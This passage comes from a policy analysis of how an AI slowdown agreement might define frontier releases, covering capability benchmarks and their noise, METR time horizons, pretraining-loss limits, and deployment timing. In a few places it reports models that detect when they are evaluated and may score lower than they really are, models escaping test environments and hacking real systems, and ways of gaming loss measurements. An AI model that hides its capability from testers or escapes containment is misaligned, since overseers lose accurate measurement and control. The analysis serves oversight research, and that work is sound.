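Only the step rule distinguishes the leader's flagship from its repaired model. The rule in the last column could also distinguish them if the parties added a margin.

### When the scores are two points out

Every score in that table is an estimate. Suppose each has a standard error of two points, which means that about two-thirds of estimates fall within two points of the truth. Suppose also that the rule requires a gain of five points, and a developer's new model is really three points better than its last frontier release. The measured gain is the difference between two uncertain scores, so its standard error is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. The testers will wrongly count the new model as a frontier release if they overestimate the gain by two points or more, which happens about 24% of the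 time. They will fail to count a model with a real gain of seven points just as often.

The size of the error strongly affects whether the testers count a release. In a simplified model of the ECI, the LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* puts the error at 0.75 points when a benchmark still has room for higher scores and at 4 points when a model scores 95% on it. If these are standard errors, the testers would count a release under the five-point rule with the following probabilities.

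| True gain (points) | Error of 0.75 on each score | Error of 2 on each score | Error of 4 on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under 0.1% | 4% | 19% |
| 3 | 3% | 24% | 36% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 97% | 76% | 64% |

If a patch that adds nothing has a 4% chance of being counted as a frontier release, a developer that ships 20 such patches a year should expect almost one false alarm a year. With a measurement error of four points, it should expect nearly four.

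Gains of about three points may also be common. At 29 points a year, three points takes a little over five weeks, which is within the four to six weeks that NelsonDP assumes between releases. dprkay also noticed pairs of models on METR's chart, 1.6 to 1.7 points apart, that appeared to be earlier and later versions of the same pretrained model. Any step much smaller than five points would start to catch such differences.

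### Tests that run out

METR's time horizons illustrate what happens when models become too capable for a test. Suppose the parties had agreed at the start of 2026 to count a release as frontier if it doubled the time horizon of the developer's previous release. At that point, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its time horizon at about twelve hours, so it would have comfortably met the threshold.

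About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) left those out, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. That is less than 1.5 times its predecessor's estimate, so Opus 4.6 would not have counted as a frontier release. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspected that Opus 4.6 was simply good at the kind of optimisation problem they contain. The agreement's drafters could reasonably have chosen either set of tasks.

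In the same analysis, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but lowered the estimate from twelve hours to nine, because the occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve and stretching it towards longer tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which ranges from almost no gain over Opus 4.5 to a thirteenfold one.

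By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not set an upper limit on its ability from the tests. METR judged the advance to be roughly on trend, partly because of a little extra information from Anthropic. Under a step rule, Anthropic would therefore have helped decide whether its own release counted as a frontier release.

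METR has since added harder tasks, and it published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's original plot had shown the time horizon of frontier models doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. At that pace, a doubling rule would apply to a leading developer about every 17 weeks, which is plausible for an agreement with a ceiling of 12 to 24 weeks. However, the full title of METR's November report adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks with checkable answers extend the scale, but much of the work that matters for AI research has no answer a program can check.

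According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy, and cautioned that other abilities may not have sped up as much. So how often anyone has to wait depends partly on which benchmarks the parties choose. More releases will count as frontier releases under an index made up mostly of coding tests than under one that gives judgement a large weight.

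METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of individual models' time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but one plausible systematic error would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is less of a problem for forecasters, who mostly need the trend, than for a slowdown agreement, which needs to classify individual models. The error would affect a step rule less than a fixed threshold, because shifting two models' horizons by the same factor leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

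Harder tests also cost more. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. Developers of frontier models could afford that, but time is scarcer. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, about as long as the first interval in NelsonDP's schedule, and it doesn't have the staff to test every notable release.

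### One model, several scores

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. The software that passed the task to the model and carried out its actions was adapted for OpenAI's models. With the standard software, the model scored 70.3%. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the perfect score, as Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

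A model's measured capability also depends on how long it thinks. Many models let the user choose this, and Epoch AI gives separate scores for specific settings, such as GPT-5 mini at medium effort and GPT-5 nano at high effort. The parties would have to name a setting. The most defensible choice is probably the highest effort and the best setup that any customer can obtain, since the agreement is about what people can do with the model. But a customer may build a better setup months after release, which would raise the model's measured capability even though the developer had changed nothing.

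At present, a developer wants a high score and works hard to find the setup that produces one. Under a step rule, it would want a low score for the new model and a high one for the old. Independent testers would have to look for a model's best performance without much help from its developer, who knows it best.

A model's behaviour may make its capability harder to measure. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, recorded more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra detected when it was being evaluated. A model that can tell a test from real work could do worse on the test than it does for customers. A developer facing a 24-week wait would have little reason to investigate why the model did worse.

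### Making the measurement better

Keeping tests private is the usual way to stop developers from training on the questions, and most of METR's tasks are already private. But private tests don't help against a model that can recognise when it is being tested, and a smaller private set gives noisier measurements than a large set of public and private tasks, as the result for Opus 4.6 illustrates.

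The testers can also run the old and new models on the same tasks with the same setup, so that any error affecting both scores equally cancels. If the two scores shared half of the two-point error in the earlier example, the chance of wrongly counting a three-point gain would fall from 24% to 16%. Repeating the tests also helps, but it reduces only the random variation between attempts. METR thinks the largest uncertainty in its time horizons comes from which tasks are in the set, and more runs of the same tasks don't reduce that.

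Using several measures makes an error in any one of them matter less. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to judge thresholds on the combined evidence of several evaluations. Separate measures also address part of the objection to a single scale. The LessWrong post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits the index into four skills. An agreement could similarly track coding, science and other abilities separately, so that an average doesn't hide a large gain in one area.

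But the parties must decide how to combine the results. If three independent measures each have a 24% chance of wrongly counting the three-point gain, requiring two of them to agree lowers the chance of a wrong count to 14%, while accepting any one raises it to 56%. Requiring all three to agree lowers it to about 1%, but a real seven-point gain would then be missed more than half the time. Safety-minded parties will prefer to count a release when any measure crosses the threshold, and developers will prefer to require all three.

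A simpler fix would be to use two thresholds. Releases with measured gains below three points would not count as frontier releases, those with gains above seven would, and those in between would be tested further. New models usually go through some weeks of testing before release anyway, so most of the extra work need not delay them. These fixes make large gains and ordinary patches fairly easy to classify, but they leave disputes about mid-sized releases. That is part of the appeal of pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on test tasks.

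### Developers who are catching up

In the table above, the follower's new flagship gains nine points but stays one point below the leader's existing model. It counts as a frontier release under the step rule but not under the rule "better than every model deployed". There are good arguments for both treatments, and a lot of money depends on the choice.

The case for exempting the follower is that its release gives the public nothing it couldn't already get. If the agreement is meant to slow the growth of the best available capability, catching up doesn't work against that goal, and customers gain from the competition. The exemption would also help persuade developers in second place to sign. Chinese companies, for example, would have less reason to join a plan that held them a few months behind American ones.

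The step rule would do more or less that. The leader and the follower would wait equally long between flagships, so the leader would keep its advantage without having to defend it. American developers and their governments might like this.

There are safety reasons, however, to count the follower's model. It may have weaker safeguards than the leader's model even if the two score equally, and the follower may never have handled a model this capable. If the follower publishes the weights, as DeepSeek does, it can't withdraw them when someone finds a fault. If an agreement uses the waiting period for outside testing, that testing should cover each developer's model, regardless of who reached that level first.

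In NelsonDP's schedule, a developer's interval grows with the number of its own counted releases. A follower that had always been exempt would therefore still have a count of zero when it overtook the leader. It would wait two weeks after its first frontier release, while the leader waited twelve or more. The parties could prevent this by setting the same interval for every developer at the frontier.

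The exemption would matter less as the waits grew longer. A follower three months behind can match the leader's latest model about 13 weeks after its release. If the leader waits only 12 weeks between releases, it will already have released a better model by then. If it waits 24, the follower catches up about halfway through the wait, and its next improvement counts as a frontier release. When the two models' scores are close, that classification would depend heavily on measurement error. With a standard error of two points on each score, a follower that is actually one point ahead would appear to be behind about 36% of the time.

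A follower could also exploit the rule by aiming each model just below the leader's score and releasing as often as it liked. The 12-month definitions prevent this because they easily cover a company three to six months behind, but that company then has to wait as long as the leader. A compromise would give catch-up releases a short, fixed wait of perhaps four weeks, long enough for some outside testing, and move a developer to the common interval once it overtakes the leader. This would reduce both the leader's protection and the follower's freedom.

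## Defining a frontier release by how well the base model predicts text

A developer can assess a base model by measuring how well it predicts text it has not seen before, without giving it any tasks. The usual measure is pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. The developer can calculate this loss as soon as pretraining ends, before deciding how to post-train the model or what to call it.

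In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that rival developers use this measure to agree on limits to AI development. His proposal concerns how capable models may become, not how often developers may release them, but a slowdown agreement could adapt it. A release would count as a frontier release if its base model's loss was lower than that of the developer's last frontier release by an agreed margin.

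### How loss and perplexity work

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token. The tester does this for every token in a test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. For a text of N tokens, where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, and so on:

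loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 40%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92. Their average, the loss, is about 0.80, which gives a perplexity of about 2.24. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.24 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Each figure determines the other, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other. OpenAI publishes the loss under the name "log-perplexity".

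Loss values from different developers are not directly comparable, partly because developers cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the losses on its tokens add up to 80 for each. If one developer's software cuts the passage into 100 tokens and the other's cuts it into 125, the models' losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any shared limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this was not hard. The parties could, for example, divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

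The choice of test text is a harder problem to solve. Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has tested its models on internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Anthropic uses its own code, and one company's code may be more repetitive than another's, and so easier to predict. A shared test text would fix this only while it stayed secret, because a model that had trained on the text could predict it from memory. An independent tester could keep the text private, but would need access to base models, which the leading companies seldom give to outsiders.

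A rule that compares each model only with the same developer's last frontier release avoids most of these difficulties, but the developer must still measure both models in the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that, with GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and that its published figures may not correct for this.

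### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict vast amounts of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent, because someone with a good predictor need only store the parts of a text it gets wrong. Pachocki holds that new and surprising abilities come mainly from better compression. Loss could therefore serve as a common measure of general intelligence, even if AI systems take over much of the work of developing new models. He also prefers loss to standard benchmarks. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race and Proposes Industry Slowdown* (2026), he told MIT Technology Review that these benchmarks are open to interpretation and can be gamed.

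OpenAI had tracked the measure privately since at least 2019. Pachocki's figures start with GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. By the formula, these scores mean that the typical probability OpenAI's models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

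Most of that improvement is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, because OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out text.

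Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. A developer whose model is at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in under five months at the recent rate of progress, or in nearly three years at the earlier rate. He also expects the main ways of checking models' behaviour to become less reliable, and models to become more aware of when people are testing or training them.

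In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki first asks developers to agree on how to evaluate such models and how to challenge the safety case for each one by the time they first use them. A safety case is the developer's argument that a model is safe enough to use. He then proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. After the first limit, developers would agree on further ones.

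He did not put a number on the first limit. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Floats an AI Stopping Point* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes him as saying that the industry "must establish a stopping point", and that agreeing on one, especially internationally, is a hard coordination problem.

Under this plan, a developer can't get past a limit just by waiting, as it can under a minimum interval. If the milestone proves hard to reach, the limit becomes a pause. The parties could combine the two plans by using loss to decide which releases start a waiting period, and keeping a few fixed limits that developers can't pass without evidence of better monitoring.

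### What a loss rule would do well

When a developer repairs a released model by post-training it again, the base model and its loss stay the same. Under a rule based on loss, the repair therefore cannot start a new waiting period, whereas noisy capability scores could trigger one by mistake. Nobody would have to decide which fixes were minor enough to allow without a wait.

A loss rule can also count improvements that a compute threshold misses, such as when better data or algorithms give a base model a lower loss for the same compute. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's Chinese-language report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus was unsure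 that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing, but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

One argument for starting the wait with the base model, even before anyone has drawn out all its abilities, is that a much better base model may lead to a series of stronger products, and testers might want extra time at the start of that series. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge and post-training as letting the model use it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and calls it an excellent research tool.

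The parties would still have to choose the margin. With a margin of 0.03, a developer on OpenAI's earlier trend would produce a frontier release about every 16 months. On the recent trend, it would produce one about every ten weeks, more often than a 12-week minimum interval would allow. The rule would therefore have hardly constrained OpenAI for three years, even though its models improved a great deal in that time, and then begun to slow it down in 2026.

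### Kaplan's figures

Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks.

First, loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's in-house capability index. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary by oaoage, reproduces the figures. The last two columns below apply two illustrative rules to them. Each rule compares a release with the last one that rule counted. One counts the release if its loss is at least 0.02 lower, and the other if its index score is at least five points higher.

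| Model, in order of release by each company | Pretraining loss | Index score | Counts under the loss rule | Counts under the index rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | Starting point | Starting point |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | Yes | No |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | No | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 | Starting point | Starting point |
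| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 133 | No | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 140 | No | Yes |

The two rules give different results for every OpenAI release after GPT-4o. Under the loss rule, o1 and o3 are minor updates, although o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o. At the 29 points a year that dprkay read from METR's chart of Anthropic's models, that gain would be about nine months of progress. GPT-4.5 is a frontier release under the loss rule, although it scores lower than o1, which OpenAI had already released.

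A loss rule measures only the base model, so it treats every model built on the same base as an update, however much more capable post-training makes it. A developer could pretrain one strong base model, go through a single waiting period, and then release a much better version every few weeks for as long as reinforcement learning kept producing gains.

Kaplan's scores come from Anthropic's own index, so the exact size of each gain is open to question, but the general pattern doesn't depend on that index. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. On that reading, apart from GPT-4.5, which was larger, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to models that reason at length. Pachocki also acknowledges in the post that letting a model reason before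 it answers does not lower its perplexity.

### How much progress escapes the measure

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much models keep improving when loss stays the same. He studied 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on recent text, corrected for differences in how the models split text into tokens, and fitted a linear relation between loss, release date and the model's score on the public Epoch Capabilities Index.

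Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 index points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that pace (95% interval 35% to 75%) remained when Ivanov held loss constant. If the result also holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Under a release rule based on loss, a developer could then improve by five index points about every nine months without making a frontier release.

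The figure would probably be higher under an agreement. Ivanov's models come from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining and post-training together. If only new base models started a wait, developers would move people and compute to post-training, and progress at a fixed loss would speed up.

Ivanov's data do help answer a different objection to OpenAI's figures. OpenAI tests on code, and Ord points out that recent models train more heavily on code, which might lower their loss on the test without making them better in general. Ivanov measured loss separately on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and the main result barely changed. This suggests code is a reasonable test text, at least for open-weight models, although losses on individual datasets did not always agree so closely.

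### Raising the loss on purpose

Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer could change its training methods or the format of the test to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. The developer could then avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing.

Suppose a base model has a loss of 0.70, and its developer alters it to give 6% of the probability at every step to a meaningless token that never appears in the test text. Every correct token now gets 94% of its former probability, which raises the loss by −ln 0.94, or about 0.06, to 0.76. When customers use the model, the developer's software blocks the meaningless token, so the model works exactly as before. Ivanov gives the more extreme example of a model that could never write the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

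An inspector with access to the base model would quickly catch either trick. Subtler methods, such as omitting training text that resembles the test, would be harder to distinguish from ordinary research choices. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thought it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities a developer cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial, but still considered a base model's perplexity harder to game than most alternatives.

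As with capability scores, an agreement would give developers a reason to prefer worse results. Researchers now want a low loss and have every reason to measure it accurately, but if a low loss meant having to wait, their company would rather report a high one. OpenAI's past figures are therefore better evidence that loss has tracked progress so far than that it would still do so under an agreement.

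### A push toward reinforcement learning

The third drawback concerns safety. If an agreement limits only pretraining, Kaplan expects developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path", according to The Rupture Brief. A badly designed training task can reward a model for something its developer didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of training tasks and found evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article.

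A loss-based definition of a frontier release would create the same incentive, though probably a weaker one, because a developer could still release a new base model after waiting. The shift could also make the next base model a bigger jump. Lorica (2026) summarizes a related warning from Anthropic in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, that developers could spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train. After a long wait, a developer might then release a base model that improved on the last one by several margins but counted as only one frontier release.

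Anthropic has its own reasons to prefer a broader measure, and OpenAI has reasons to prefer one it has used for years, but Kaplan's argument about incentives doesn't depend on Anthropic's data. Developers already get large gains from reinforcement learning, and a rule that made them wait when they improved pretraining would make those gains more attractive.

### Using loss alongside other measures

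Despite their dispute over one number, the two companies partly agree. Pachocki's limits already include "other measurements", and Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) describes the companies as agreeing on measuring but not on the limit.

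The obvious measure to combine with loss in a release rule is a capability index. The parties would then have to decide how to combine them. On Kaplan's figures, if a release counted whenever it beat the last frontier release by the margin on either measure, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 would all have counted. If it had to do so on both, only GPT-4.5 would have counted, although it scores lowest of the three on the index. Of these rules, only the either-or rule captures large gains from post-training, but it also produces the false alarms that a loss rule avoids.

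Loss could also help testers notice when a capability score is too low. This can happen because the model recognizes the test or because nobody found the setup that brings out its best performance. Neither problem affects loss measured by an independent tester on private text. If a new base model has a much lower loss than the last one but the finished model gets about the same capability score, testers have good reason to suspect that the score is too low and to test further before ruling that the release is minor.

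Other researchers mostly welcomed OpenAI's figures but disagreed about how to use them. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible pacing schemes. Mowshowitz also thinks it is useful, but says it leaves out "at least half the picture" because it covers only pretraining. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. This uncertainty matters more for Pachocki's limits, which are meant to stop development before dangerous abilities appear, than for a release rule, which only has to detect a large advance.

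Stein-Perlman rejects restricting models by their capability, because developers who honoured a limit on loss would still find better algorithms, and a rival that stole them could quickly end the slowdown. Stein-Perlman would rather cap developers' compute, with delaying deployment as the second choice, and thinks it crucial to limit AI research as well as the models it produces.

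## Whether to count public releases, internal use or training

Compute, capability scores and loss measure how big an advance a model is, but the agreement must also define when the waiting period starts. It could start when the developer begins pretraining, finishes training, first uses the model in its own research, shares it with a few selected customers or sells it to everyone. These steps are often spread over many months. The choice of date determines whether the rule delays customers, by restricting sales, or the people building the next model, by restricting research use.

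People who call for pacing often don't say whether they mean public releases, internal use or training. Leicht argues that unless people first separate the types of pacing and the politics of each, opponents will attack proposals nobody has made and supporters will promise benefits that never arrive.

### The case for counting public releases

As NelsonDP notes, anyone can see when a developer releases a model, so checking that it has waited long enough takes almost no effort. Internal use is much harder to check. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that auditors can't verify even a simple delay on internal use without reliable records of how a company uses its chips, because the company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Rival companies, especially American and Chinese ones, might take years to agree on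 opening such records, but they could start counting releases almost at once.

A release is also when outsiders first get access to a model, including people who want to misuse it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. A minimum interval between releases would give every developer time for such work, and software companies time to fix their products before attackers get a stronger model.

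Rivals respond to releases too. They can test a released model, copy its features and train their own models on its output. The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Delaying releases would delay the distillation, though algorithms can leak without a release. Developers might also hurry less if they knew that no competitor could launch for another 12 weeks, but it's hard to say how much less.

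### What developers could still do during the wait

Under a rule that limits only public releases, a developer can keep training models and use its best ones internally. Suppose it has to wait 24 weeks between releases, and the time horizon of frontier models keeps doubling every four months. By the end of the wait, its staff could be using a model with a time horizon about 2.6 times as long as that of the model on sale.

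This matters more now that AI does so much of the research. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic says it has met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. A rule that covers only releases would not limit this speedup, and could slightly increase it by freeing compute for research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. If postponing a launch cut the compute needed for customers by a quarter, and the company moved the spare chips to research, its researchers would have about 7% more compute.

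Models can also do damage before anyone releases them. Johnson describes a summer in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments, and some hacked into real systems. A longer wait before release could mean more months of internal use with the same weak controls.

With longer waits, the public and its representatives also learn about new abilities later. A government might be debating a model on sale while the developer is already using a much stronger one.

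How much this counts against a release rule depends on the agreement's aim. Counting release dates is reasonable if the parties want time to test products and prepare for their effects. If they mainly want to stop AI from speeding up AI research, a release rule restricts the wrong event.

### What "public deployment" covers

Developers usually release a model in stages. They may first let outside testers try it, then offer it to selected organizations or as a preview, and later sell access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. They may also build the model into a product or publish its weights.

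California's SB 53 defines deployment broadly. A developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. One outside customer is enough, even if the model isn't available to the public. The law treats internal use separately and requires large developers to report to the state on catastrophic risks from it.

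NelsonDP's phrase "first public deployment" suggests a narrower test, perhaps that any ordinary customer can obtain the model. The two tests compare as follows.

| Who has access | Deployed under SB 53's definition? | Available to ordinary customers? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | No | No |
| Outside testers evaluating the model | No | No |
| Selected organizations using it for their own work | Yes | No |
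| Anyone who signs up for a preview | Yes | Yes, unless places are scarce |
| Any customer of a paid API | Yes | Yes |
| Users of a product with the model inside | Yes | Yes, though they may not know it |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Yes | Yes |

Outsiders can't always tell when a model was released. A developer can switch an existing chatbot or coding tool to a new model without announcing it, or send the new model only a small share of users' requests as a trial. Outsiders might notice a change in the answers, but couldn't prove that a new model was responsible. The parties would need the developer's records to settle the date, so a release rule would still require some of the inspection it was meant to avoid.

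If previews didn't count as releases, a developer could keep a model in preview for a year and sell it to most of the customers who matter without ever starting a new waiting period.

Access can also shrink after a release. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models. A sensible agreement would still use the original release date. If withdrawing a model cancelled its release, a developer could withdraw one shortly before launching the next and avoid the required wait between releases.

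### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations so they could secure their software. It declined to release the model publicly, saying the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

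Under SB 53's definition, Mythos Preview was probably deployed in April. The selected organizations may have helped Anthropic evaluate the model, but they were mainly using it to find flaws in their own software. The narrower test would not count a release until 9 June.

If developers had to wait 12 weeks between frontier releases, the choice would have affected when Anthropic could launch its next model. If only general availability counted, the wait would have run from Fable 5's release on 9 June to 1 September. If the April deployment of Mythos Preview counted, the wait would have ended between late June and late July, depending on the day in April. Fable 5 came out before then, so it would have been too early if the parties had treated it as a second frontier release. If they had treated it as Mythos Preview with safeguards added, it could have gone ahead, and Anthropic could have launched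 its next model six to ten weeks sooner than if only general availability counted.

Each test also has a loophole. If any outside access starts the wait, a developer can give each new model to one friendly customer the day training ends and let the wait run while it prepares the general launch. The public might then see two flagships only a couple of weeks apart. If only general availability starts the wait, a developer can sell the model to large businesses for months beforehand. But the narrower test doesn't penalize a developer for giving defenders early access to a dangerous model, as Anthropic did in April, and that kind of access seems worth protecting.

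A time limit on restricted access would largely close both loopholes. For example, the wait could start at general release or 60 days after the first outside use, whichever came first. For Mythos, the wait would have started between 31 May and 9 June. The developer would have time to let defenders prepare but couldn't keep a model in preview indefinitely. A token early customer would bring the start forward only a little.

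In August 2026, the White House planned to vet models before wide release. Under that wording, the government would have vetted Fable 5 before its launch in June, but Mythos Preview could have gone to its chosen users in April without vetting. "Wide" would need a definition for the same reasons as "public".

### Waiting before a model does research

Amodei's November outline for federal legislation would impose a waiting period before a new model could help build the next one. In the passage that Lifland quotes, the wait applies to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". It would start at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei wants to draw a line somewhere between routine help, such as writing code to filter data, and AI systems that build their own successors without human intervention or understanding, which he calls "full RSI"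 (recursive self-improvement). The passage doesn't quantify "significantly", so the parties would still need something like a set increase on a capability index.

Anthropic is trying a shorter delay than the recommended 60 to 90 days. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier", it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). It can use the model for safety and security work from the start, as Parekh notes in *AI* (2026). Amodei says the delay may get longer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter delay partly to commercial pressure.

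The trial leaves two points for Anthropic to judge. The first is whether a model "advances the frontier" when it beats Anthropic's previous best but not a competitor's. The second is when training has ended, since a developer may keep post-training a model for months, and an early version might already be useful for research.

annawang's proposal dates the model more exactly. During training, a developer saves copies of the weights, known as checkpoints. It would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint it wanted to use, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change. Nobody could use that checkpoint internally, except for safety testing, until a set number of days after the filing. annawang suggests starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The developer could go on training in the meantime. annawang decided against blocking that too, because developers would then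 have a reason to pull fewer checkpoints for testing.

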